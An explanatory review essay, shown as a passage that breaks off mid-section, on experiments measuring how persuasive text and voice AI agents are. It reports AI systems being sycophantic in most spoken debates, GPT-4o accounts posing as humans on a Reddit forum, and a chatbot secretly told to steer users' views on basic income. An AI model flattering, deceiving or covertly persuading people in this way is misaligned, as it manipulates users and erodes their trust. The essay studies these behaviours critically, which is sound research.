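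Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. The money was real, but a share of an unexpected pound is easy to give away. The canvassers also had to type their messages and could not paste in prepared answers.

It is less clear that information explains this result. The AI had the same instruction in every conversation, so the experiment did not compare factual appeals with other kinds. Participants rated their partner on seven ways of encouraging donations, and the AI scored higher on all of them. The largest difference was in helping people form a concrete plan to act, not in supplying facts. Some of the same researchers had previously found that information-dense conversations have less effect on political action than on political attitudes.

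Most of the influence wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after a political conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers also offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation on donations, and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

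### When more information does not help

Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven newer models either that kind of instruction or a plain instruction to persuade. In two experiments with 19,145 people, the models argued by text about a $15 minimum wage in the US and about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. The table shows how many percentage points each model, under each instruction, added to the share of people who took its side.

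| Model | Experiment | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 2 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

With the instruction, GPT-5 went from the most persuasive version in the second experiment to nearly the least. Claude and Grok seemed to benefit, but their gains were small compared with the margins of error. The safest reading is that the instruction clearly hurt the GPT models and did little for the others. On average across all the models, it made no difference.

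To find out why, Chen and colleagues had an LLM rate the use of ten strategies in 4,790 conversations. Another LLM had identified the strategies in samples of the transcripts. Using sources and numbers was not associated with attitude change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone sign a petition, were associated with the largest shifts, and GPT-5 used them most under the plain instruction. Hedging and rebutting the other person were associated with smaller shifts.

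These correlations are hard to interpret because an agent adapts to the person. It may suggest a petition only after someone has started to agree, and it may argue more with someone who resists. The ratings also covered how prominent the sources and figures were, whereas the 2025 study counted claims. A reply can make many claims without citing anything. Still, the findings are evidence against a simple rule that more facts persuade more. They are weaker evidence against the broader view that agents persuade through their words, since a call to action is also verbal persuasion.

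In the first experiment, some participants watched a 30 to 60 second video of a person arguing for the lower college fees, which raised support by 13.5 points. Typed conversations with an AI on the same issue raised it by 20.3 points. The AI was more persuasive than the speaking human despite having no voice or face, although it had several times as long to make its case.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between LLMs and humans of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This result does not necessarily contradict the victories over human experts, because the search ended in May 2025, the newest model in the data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons used single written messages instead of conversations.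 In those comparisons, an AI had little chance to benefit from answering quickly and at length.

The results varied widely between studies. The AI model, the format and the topic together explained about 82% of that variation, but none was significant alone, and with only 12 results a statistical model can fit well by chance. The review is a useful warning against assuming that AI always persuades better than people, but it does not test whether information is the reason when AI does persuade better.

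### Giving the agent a personality

Wording can also make an agent seem gloomy, confident or sentimental. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects donations. In the experiment, 360 people chatted by text for three minutes with Alex, a GPT-4o agent raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Alex had eight versions, each combining one option from every row of the table.

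| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Optimistic: success stories and constant hope | Pessimistic: loss and death, with no mention of hope |
| Authority | Authoritative: statements, "we" and few signs of doubt | Submissive: hesitation, apologies, questions and "I" |
| Reasoning | Rational: statistics and research | Emotional: personal stories, grief and joy |

Each participant then received a virtual €10 and decided how much to give. Donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions. People gave slightly more to pessimistic agents, but this result was only borderline significant. Attitude explained only about 1% of the variation in donations. Neither authority nor reasoning had a detectable effect.

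The effects on feelings were much clearer. After talking with a pessimistic agent, people felt almost two points worse on a picture-based scale, and they felt less in control. They also found pessimistic agents less trustworthy and less competent, and rational agents more competent than emotional ones.

Across all participants, each extra point of trust in the agent went with almost €1 more in donations. People who already cared about wildlife may have both trusted the agent more and given more, so designing an agent to earn more trust would not necessarily raise donations. The pessimistic agents earned less trust and, if anything, raised more money, though this difference is uncertain and may be due to chance. If it is real, those agents may have worked through guilt or sadness, which would concern anyone who thinks persuasion should leave people able to reason.

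The experiment was a limited test of wording. With about 180 people per attitude, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. Replies had to stay under 50 words, so even the rational version had little room for facts. Some of the styles were also hard to recognise. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% recognised the agent's attitude but only 59% recognised its level of authority. Fewer than a quarter of those who talked with an optimistic, submissive agent described it as submissive, perhaps because cheerful words sound confident even among many apologies.

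### Argument and flattery in a spoken conversation

Frantzi and colleagues studied verbal strategies in speech. In their experiment with 616 people in the UK, most participants talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. These conversations lasted about ten minutes on average. A synthesiser spoke the model's replies, and participants could interrupt. The researchers told one version of the agent to hold that feminism has not gone far enough, told another to hold that it has gone too far, and gave a third no position. They did not instruct any version to persuade. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

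Participants rated their opinion before and after on an 11-point scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Compared with the control group, opinions shifted by −0.96 with the "not far enough" agent, +0.38 with the "too far" agent and −0.37 with the agent that had no assigned position, all statistically significant. A developer who gives an agent no opinion to defend may therefore still influence users. The topic may explain part of the imbalance, because there may be fewer widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far, and some people may have hesitated to admit to that view.

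The experiment shows that a spoken agent can change opinions, but it cannot isolate the effect of the voice. No participants read the same replies as text, and the researchers coded only transcripts. The largest shift equals 9.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, close to the average effect of the typed conversations in 2025. This suggests that a voice may add little, but the topics, models and instructions differed too much to be confident.

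The transcripts suggest why the "not far enough" agent did better. Frantzi and colleagues used another LLM, which they had checked against human coders, to code the agents' strategies. The "not far enough" agent introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations and usually responded to people's reasons for their views. The "too far" agent used evidence in 88%, but it hedged and pivoted far more often, and when someone disagreed with it, it addressed that person's reasons only 24.5% of the time. These differences don't prove that the strategies caused the result. The "too far" agent also used evidence more often than the agent with no position (73% of conversations), yet the two moved opinions by almost the same amount.

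The agents were sycophantic in nearly all conversations. Sycophancy is an agent's tendency to flatter, validate or agree with the user more than is warranted, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It might help an agent persuade, since people may listen more willingly to someone who seems to be on their side. Frantzi and colleagues also counted an agent as sycophantic if it disagreed so gently that the user's view went unchallenged. By this standard, 87% of conversations with each of the two opinionated agents were sycophantic, as were 98% of those with the third.

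How persuasive people found an agent was a poor guide to how much it changed their opinions. People who had a sycophantic conversation felt better about it, thought the agent agreed with them more, and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more. People also found all three agents about equally persuasive, although one had changed opinions more than twice as much as the others.

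The absence of a link between sycophancy and opinion change is weaker evidence than it may seem. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, so there were few to compare with the rest. The estimate's margin of error is about half a point either way, which is larger than two of the three shifts in the experiment. The researchers also did not control when the agents flattered, and the agents may have done so more with people who were pleasant or easy to agree with. To test whether "That's a really sharp question" sells more subscriptions, researchers would have to assign the compliment at random and keep the rest of the call the same.

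## The view that speech persuades by making the agent seem human

Some researchers think a voice makes an agent more persuasive mainly because it leads people to treat the agent as a person. In their view, no particular pitch or pace is essential, and the information can be the same as in a text message. For example, a compliment such as "That's a really sharp question" should mean little from a phone agent, since it takes no effort and the developer may have asked for it. If it pleases the caller anyway, the caller is reacting to the software much as people react to one another. If this view is right, the same words should persuade more in a humanlike voice than in a robotic one, and more in speech than in text.

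### Computers as social actors

The idea goes back to experiments in the early 1990s by the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues. People tend to rate an interviewer's work more kindly when the interviewer asks for the rating than when somebody else does. Nass's group tested whether people would be as polite to a computer. A desktop computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, told every student that they had 8 of 12 answers right, and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer on the same machine, and ten others rated it on an identical machine in another room. Those who used the same machine gave it higher ratings, averaging 5.6 compared with 4.5.

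People were polite to a computer that had no voice or face and called itself "this computer". Nass's group later found the same politeness towards computers that talked. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews these and similar experiments, in which people also returned favours to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them. It concludes that people follow social rules "mindlessly", out of habit and without believing that the machine has feelings. This account became known as "computers are social actors".

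Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves gave an evolutionary reason, summarised in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023). For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive and usually human. People therefore developed fast, automatic reactions to social behaviour, and thirty years of computers is too short to change them.

If a silent desktop computer can trigger these reactions, a talking agent should trigger them more strongly, because speech carries many more signs of a person. Recent speech models add to those signs. *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* (Croucher, 2026) describes Dessa, a model from the payments company Block that laughs mid-sentence, interrupts, and murmurs while the other person talks. Block trained it only on recorded human conversation. Dessa is still a research preview with selected demonstrations,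 but it shows what developers are aiming for.

Nass and Moon say that people respond socially to a computer even though they know it is a machine, and explicitly reject the explanation that people see it as human. This claim is easy to confuse with the view of many later researchers, who say that an agent persuades to the extent that it seems human, and who measure how human it seems by asking people. If Nass and Moon are right, a caller could rate the phone agent as completely machine-like and still find it hard to say no, whereas on the later view a low rating should mean little influence. Questionnaires about human-likeness can therefore test only the later view.

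### Are people still polite to computers?

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 people, following the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines. The original study, with only 20 students, had found a very large difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. Heyselaar's estimate was close to zero, with a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation, so the replication could have missed a small effect but not one as large as the original.

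Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, a computer that commented on someone's performance surprised people. If so, talking agents may also lose some of their influence as people get used to them. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a related proposal that people who often use such agents develop habits specific to machines and stop applying the ones they use with people.

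The replication doesn't settle the question for speech, because Heyselaar deliberately used a plain desktop computer without sound. Participants may also have assumed that the two computers were connected and so been equally polite on both. But the failure to replicate removes one of the main reasons to believe that social responses to machines are automatic and permanent, so supporters of the view need evidence from talking agents.

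### From a humanlike voice to a decision

In the version that most researchers now test, a humanlike voice gives the caller a sense of social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone and not just with a device. That feeling raises trust, which makes the caller more willing to follow a recommendation. Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Is voice really persuasive?*, suggest this might happen because a caller who senses a person may assume that the agent wants to help, and be slower to notice that it is there to sell. Politeness could also play a part, since people who would feel rude cutting off a salesperson may feel some of the same reluctance with software.

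Reasonable evidence supports the early steps. In a survey of about 500 people who use assistants such as Alexa and Siri, reported by the University of Portsmouth, users rated social presence highest, above usefulness and ease of use. Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020), in *The Human Takes It All*, played 95 adults short clips of a human voice and two synthetic ones, IBM's Watson and the voice of the robot Sophia. Listeners rated the human voice higher on every positive quality, including trustworthiness. They also found speakers less eerie the more human they sounded, although the researchers had expected an "uncanny valley", in which an almost human voice seems creepy.

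These ratings were of clips averaging six seconds, and most came from people whose first language was not English. Sounding human was also linked to being liked for only one of the two synthetic voices. The effect of a voice also depends on what the agent does. In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024) varied both the voice of a team's assistant and the quality of its contributions. A more humanlike voice made the assistant seem more or less human depending on how helpful it was.

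The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) reports that people enjoyed voice assistants more when they had humanlike voices, and that greater enjoyment went with a lower sense of security risk and less intention to stop using the assistant. If that is right, the voice changes how risky an assistant feels without changing how it handles anyone's data. Because the voice would be working through enjoyment, a user might relax without ever deciding that the assistant deserves trust. A user who feels safer may still refuse a spoken permission request.

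An earlier online experiment with 180 people, Voorveld and Araujo's *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, seems to point the other way. It compared imagined recommendations from a smart speaker, a talking phone and text on a phone screen, and people worried most about security with the smart speaker. The two findings are compatible because the Kansas researchers studied how human a voice is, while Voorveld and Araujo also varied the device. People may worry about a device with a microphone in their living room whatever voice it uses.

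### Speech, "I" and conversational wording

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024) tested two ways to make an agent seem human, speech and first-person wording. In the study, 2,165 US adults used a system that looked like an LLM. Some only read its answers, while others also heard them. The system referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". Participants who also heard the answers found the system more humanlike and rated its information as more accurate. Saying "I" raised the accuracy ratings and made the information seem less risky to rely on, but only in one of the contexts tested.

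With a sample that large, this is some of the best evidence that speech can make the same information more credible. But participants only rated the answers and did not act on them. The researchers also kept the text when they added speech, so participants could read anything they missed, which a phone caller cannot do.

Wording can have a similar effect without a voice. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports experiments by the media researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. A conversational style weakened people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement. This supports the idea that seeming human builds trust, but it makes voice less distinctive, because a developer may get much of the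 same benefit from friendly phrasing, which is verbal persuasion.

People also do not always want a machine to sound human. The Marketing Science Institute's research summary, *How to Communicate With AI Agents*, reports that people prefer to share information with a human agent by voice but with an AI agent by text, because text seems more authentic for a machine. A caller who finds a chatty voice fake might tell the phone agent less about the team's needs, giving it less information to base a recommendation on.

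### The camera experiment

The most direct support for this view as a whole comes from *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2024), a University of Amsterdam study in which 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera. The researchers looked at a text version, a standard synthetic voice, and a voice whose prosody fitted what the user already knew.

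In languages such as English, speakers constantly stress the words that carry new information and pass lightly over what the listener already has in mind, usually without noticing. If a caller asks which plan includes shared billing, a human would say "*Pro* has shared billing", because the caller has just mentioned billing. If the caller asks what Pro includes, the stress moves to "Pro has shared *billing*". Each version sounds wrong as an answer to the other question. A synthesiser that works sentence by sentence has no record of what the caller has just said, so it may stress the wrong word. In *Do Prosody and Embodiment Influence the Perceived Naturalness*, Röhr, Baumann and colleagues used the output of off-the-shelf synthesisers as their example of inadequate stress.

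People who heard the well-fitted voice had a better opinion of the camera brand than people who read the text. They also found the agent more humanlike and the recommendation more personal, and these two impressions statistically accounted for the difference. Voorveld and colleagues conclude that good prosody can bring synthetic speech above a quality threshold where people start to hear it as human.

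However, the comparison with text does not show that prosody made the difference, because any voice might have beaten text, even without good prosody. Only a comparison between the well-fitted voice and the standard voice isolates prosody, and the researchers' main result is the comparison with text. With about 70 people in each of three groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage over the standard voice.

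The explanation has the same weakness as Van Zant and Berger's account of confidence, since someone who liked the camera may have judged the agent more generously as a result. The feeling of personalisation suggests that an agent that stresses the right word may also persuade because it seems to have listened, which listeners may value even when they know it is a machine. Well-placed stress also makes speech easier to follow, which could make a recommendation more persuasive whether or not the agent seems human.

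### When text seemed more human than speech

Two years earlier, some of the same researchers had found nearly the opposite. Ischen and colleagues had 450 Dutch adults ask an assistant for a pasta recipe. The assistant listed 11 ingredients and named a brand for five of them. One group typed and read, another spoke and listened, and a third spoke and listened while the conversation appeared on the screen. The researchers expected the assistant to seem more human when it spoke, partly because Cho and colleagues had found this before.

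| Version | People | How human the agent seemed, 1–7 | Mental effort, 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 203 | 4.20 | 3.11 |
| Voice with text on screen | 134 | 3.84 | 3.41 |
| Voice only | 113 | 3.59 | 3.49 |

Contrary to the theory, the text agent seemed significantly more human than either talking version. But much as the theory predicts, people who found the agent more human also had better opinions of the brands and more intention to buy them. Ischen and colleagues suggest that readers had few clues about the agent and imagined the rest, while the voice constantly reminded listeners that they were dealing with a machine. The voice was "Xander", a synthetic male voice that came with the Chrome browser in 2020.

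The experiment is also the main source for the claim that voice tires people and so weakens persuasion. That claim is much too strong. When the researchers compared the three groups pair by pair, the differences in effort were not significant. They appeared only in a larger statistical model, which linked more effort to more awareness that the agent was trying to sell something, and more awareness to less intention to buy. Multiplying these links gives the size of the whole effect:

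0.38 × 0.12 × (−0.19) ≈ −0.01.

The first number is the extra effort with voice, the second is how much awareness rises with each point of effort, and the third is how much purchase intention changes with each point of awareness. Their product is a hundredth of a point on a seven-point scale, which is too small for a shop to notice.

People who worked harder seemed to pay more attention to what the agent was doing, although the researchers had expected effort to distract them from the sales attempt. Showing the text on screen did not reduce effort, so the effort may have come from speaking to the assistant rather than listening to it.

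The groups may not have been fully comparable. The researchers excluded more than 700 people, mainly for failing attention checks, barely using the assistant or being unable to recall its recommendation. The voice groups ended up much smaller than the text group and less familiar with virtual assistants. The researchers adjusted for familiarity, but people who keep using an awkward voice interface may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

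The results of the recipe and camera experiments are consistent if a voice helps only when it sounds good enough. Xander would not meet that standard, but a voice with well-placed stress would. However, this explanation came after the results, and the experiments also differed in product, size and procedure. If it is correct, voices such as Dessa should have a clear advantage over text, and experiments with 2020 voices would be poor evidence either way about current agents.

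### Audio in a belief-tracing experiment

Experiments with LLMs have so far done little to test that prediction. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's views on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement after each of the agent's four messages, so the researchers could see when beliefs changed. About half of the people tracked this way barely changed their minds. The others changed their views a good deal early on, then moved partway back.

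One group could speak to the agent and heard its replies in a synthetic voice. Their beliefs moved significantly more than those of a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. This shows that an agent can persuade when it talks, but not that speech makes it more persuasive. Participants also saw a transcript during the conversation, so they could have been persuaded by reading. The groups were small as well. The published totals imply that the control group had nine people. With 24 people in the audio group and 32 in the main text group, a comparison of the two could reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is several times larger than most effects of voice on attitudes.

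### OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports a much larger experiment, run while the company was preparing to release Advanced Voice Mode. It included more than 3,800 people in US states where one party was almost certain to win the Senate race. Participants either listened to a recorded clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI then measured how their hypothetical party preferences had changed, and did so again a week later.

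OpenAI states that the AI clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones. We can tell from these ratios which figure in its chart belongs to which speaker, and we can infer the human figures after a week from the order of the chart.

| What people heard | Immediate effect | Effect after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Clip, GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
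| Clip, human | 7.82% | 1.19% |
| Conversation, GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation, human | 8.85% | 1.78% |

The AI's effect had almost disappeared after a week. The human effects also shrank by 80% or more, so the fading was not specific to artificial voices. Party preference may be hard to change for long. In the 2025 typed conversations, which were about single issues, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect lasted a month.

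The human speakers beat GPT-4o, which fits the human-likeness view but doesn't prove it. Newer models beat even elite debaters in typed conversations, so people may lose their advantage when they type and regain it when they speak. But other differences could also explain the result. The human speakers chose their own words in conversation, GPT-4o is much older than the models that beat the debaters, and a spoken AI can't send long replies instantly.

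In text, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message from it, but in speech, a conversation was no more persuasive than a recording. The small gap between 6.08 and 5.74 could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of the large benefit that conversation brought in text. For the human speakers, a conversation was slightly more persuasive than a recording.

Neither result shows whether GPT-4o would have persuaded better in speech than in text. OpenAI rated the voice as a low persuasion risk and the text as a borderline medium one, but this difference doesn't establish that text is the stronger medium, because the two tests measured different outcomes and used different human benchmarks. The text test measured opinions on issues such as abortion and the minimum wage, and compared the AI with professionally written articles.

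The test is now mainly of historical interest because it predates GPT‑Live by two years. Later experiments with voice agents, even large ones, have not necessarily tested the same thing. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to change the political views of 4,300 people by phone, but the experiment compared male and female voices and had no text version.

### How much an agent can say aloud

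Spoken conversation is slow, and better voices cannot change that. The spoken debates on feminism that Frantzi and colleagues studied averaged 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, or about 126 words a minute for both speakers together. One person can talk faster than that, but in a conversation people also pause, think and wait for each other.

If the agent does two-thirds of the talking, it can say about 870 words in the whole conversation. In the typed experiments against expert humans, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, so the spoken agent has room for about three replies of that length. Conversations in the 2025 experiments usually had seven exchanges, and seven such replies would total more than 2,000 words. The AI made about 37 claims in each typed conversation with a debater. At the same number of claims per word, the spoken agent could make about 16.

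The loss of claims matters if dense information drives persuasion. At the 2025 rate of about 0.3 points of opinion change per claim, losing 21 claims would reduce opinion change by about 6 points. The experiments against debaters suggest a smaller reduction. Slowing the AI down removed about 25 claims per conversation and erased its lead of about 4 points, so 21 claims would be worth a little over 3 points. Both estimates are rough because the claims may not have caused the whole effect, but they suggest that the voice would have to add about 3 to 6 points to match text.

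That is a demanding target, about equal to the effect of a persuasive tone of voice in Van Zant and Berger's experiments. A human-sounding voice might do more in a long conversation than a tone of voice does in a short recording. Frantzi and colleagues' most effective spoken agent moved opinions by 9.6 points, so a limited number of words does not make an agent harmless. Perhaps it needed fewer claims than the typed experiments suggest, or something about the spoken conversation made up for the missing claims.

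The agent may produce less than two-thirds of the words in a conversation. Modi Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between business students and an AI that took the opposite side. Students who spoke used roughly twice as many words per debate as students who typed, a difference of about 263 words, and they covered a wider range of ideas. The students chose whether to speak or type, but most did both during the term, and the analysis compared each student's spoken debates with their typed ones. The researchers did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

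If callers do half of the talking, the agent has room for only about 12 claims, the same number as the slowed AI that only tied with the coached debaters. But callers who talk more also reveal more. If a caller mentions a chaotic month of unpaid invoices, the phone agent can bring up the feature of Pro that would help, and one relevant claim may persuade more than five from a list. Tailoring added little in the typed experiments, but those participants said less.

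Developers can partly avoid the limit by speeding up the voice, though very fast speech makes strong arguments less persuasive. In an app, though not on an ordinary phone call, they can also show text while the agent talks. Moore and colleagues' participants got both speech and text, as did one of Ischen and colleagues' groups. This combination would let an agent sound human and still present a dense page of claims.

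An agent that only talks may benefit from the limit, because with room for just 12 or 16 claims about Pro, it is less likely to run out of true ones.

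## The view that influence shrinks in real life

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk with an agent about a chosen topic and measured the effect within minutes. Sceptics accept that agents can persuade people under those conditions, but doubt that the same agents have much influence on people who came to do something else, can leave when they like and may not make a decision until days later.

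### The sceptics' case

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. A campaign could build a chatbot that moves opinions by 9 points in nine minutes, but it would still have to find voters who want to spend nine minutes arguing with it. AI writes arguments almost for free, but its saving over traditional campaigning is useful rather than large once the price of reaching people is included. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

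The researchers who ran the 2025 experiments with 19 LLMs noted that the long, information-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to bring about in the real world, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*.

People also hear from more than one side. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that AI-written content for opposing positions cancels out. For this to happen, the same people must hear both sides, and the two must be about equally persuasive. That is plausible in an election with two well-funded parties, but less plausible when a caller asks a software company's phone agent about subscriptions, because no competitor is on the line.

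The effects also fade. GPT-4o's spoken influence on party preference had almost gone after a week, and the typed political arguments had little remaining effect after ten months. However, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Fading also matters less when people act immediately. A caller who chooses Pro and regrets it that evening has already paid, whereas a voter has to stay persuaded until election day.

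Finally, people can change their answers without changing what they do, and even the AI that raised money for Save the Children asked only for part of a £1 bonus. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so we should be able to see them working, and argues that we can't. This argument is the weakest part of the case, because a shift of a point or two in an election would be very hard to trace to chatbots, and people who run covert campaigns don't publish their results.

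One comparison even suggests that experiments can understate how persuasive AI is in real life. OpenAI had people rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Linch reports that when researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, the accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing minds. The accounts lied about who they were, which few laboratory studies would allow. But people post on that forum to have their views challenged, so the accounts didn't have to win anyone's attention.

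### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, directly tested the argument about attention. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone version, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent at least four weeks getting used to the chatbot by planning trips, checking political claims and doing other small tasks.

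The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In one group, of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could bring up UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as in a chat about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. Participants in all three groups received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

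After eight weeks, everyone answered three questions about UBI. One of the two comparison groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in an ordinary survey experiment, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Everyone then answered the questions again. This design let the researchers compare the two kinds of persuasion on the same topic and in the same population.

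The researchers had picked a topic that favoured persuasion. Few Americans have firm opinions about UBI, politicians rarely discuss it, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about money and work. The table shows how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For the last row, they treated support for a UBI of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imagined referendum.

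| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Attitude, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Imagined vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The first interval includes zero and excludes any average effect above about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues still count the result as statistically significant because they had committed in advance to a one-sided test, which detects only movement in the intended direction. The data also do not rule out effects that would matter, since the interval for the imagined vote reaches 3.7 points, more than the margin in many elections.

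Few people were campaigning about UBI at the time, so participants probably came across few competing messages. The hidden persuasion failed even so, which supports the argument about attention but hardly tests the argument that competing messages cancel out.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up UBI. It mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention, even though the researchers stepped in to raise exposure. After five weeks, when only a third had seen a mention, they added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups.

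Rarity explains only part of the result, however. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its average effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That doubles the estimate but leaves it at a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Rarity therefore explains a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap, and something else must explain the remaining factor of five. More mentions did not seem to increase the effect either. The third of people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but they did not change their minds more than the bottom third did.

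One likely reason is that the mentions were brief. The sentences naming UBI came to about 54 words in a typical hidden attempt and 212 words in the open conversation. A remark about UBI at the end of household budget advice is a much weaker argument than several minutes of facts.

Timing probably contributed as well. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas some people in the other group had last read about UBI weeks earlier. The hidden instruction had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one within a week. These figures are only suggestive, because people's choice of topics determined who was counted, but they are consistent with an effect that fades. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because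 the first effect was so small. Nobody knows, then, how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. If it had faded like the effect of GPT-4o's typed conversations in 2025, of which about two-fifths remained after a month, about 0.14 would have been left. The effect of the open conversation would then have been about four times as large as that of the hidden persuasion, rather than ten times.

An earlier pilot on the same service showed that covert persuasion can work if someone else makes sure the subject comes up. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, after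 about nine weeks.

A company could create more chances to persuade by letting its chatbot raise politics more often, but users might notice. Even with this restrained version, people were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each, although they sent about as many messages as other participants during the eight weeks. However, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a determined company could also train the model to persuade or steer it towards biased sources.

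The chatbot had a hands-free voice mode, but the researchers did not vary whether people typed or talked, so the experiment tested hidden persuasion through wording, not through sound. Vocal persuasion might find openings more often, because it adds nothing to the transcript that could look out of place. It would still need a relevant sentence, since the chatbot could not stress the word "Pro" in a conversation about holiday plans.

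The result is also easier to apply to politics than to shopping. Only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. By contrast, someone who phones a software company about subscriptions has already raised the topic, is listening, and intends to choose. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports that a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3% in a field experiment on a large international shopping platform. The comparison was with no service at all, so much of the increase may have come from useful answers rather than pressure. Customers also did not return more of their purchases, which suggests that the chatbot did not talk many of them into things they didn't want. But the effect was large, and it came from people spending their own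 money in an ordinary shop.

### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that effects do not consistently shrink at each step from attitude to behaviour. If they did, the small shifts in attitude that sceptics expect should produce even smaller changes in what people do.

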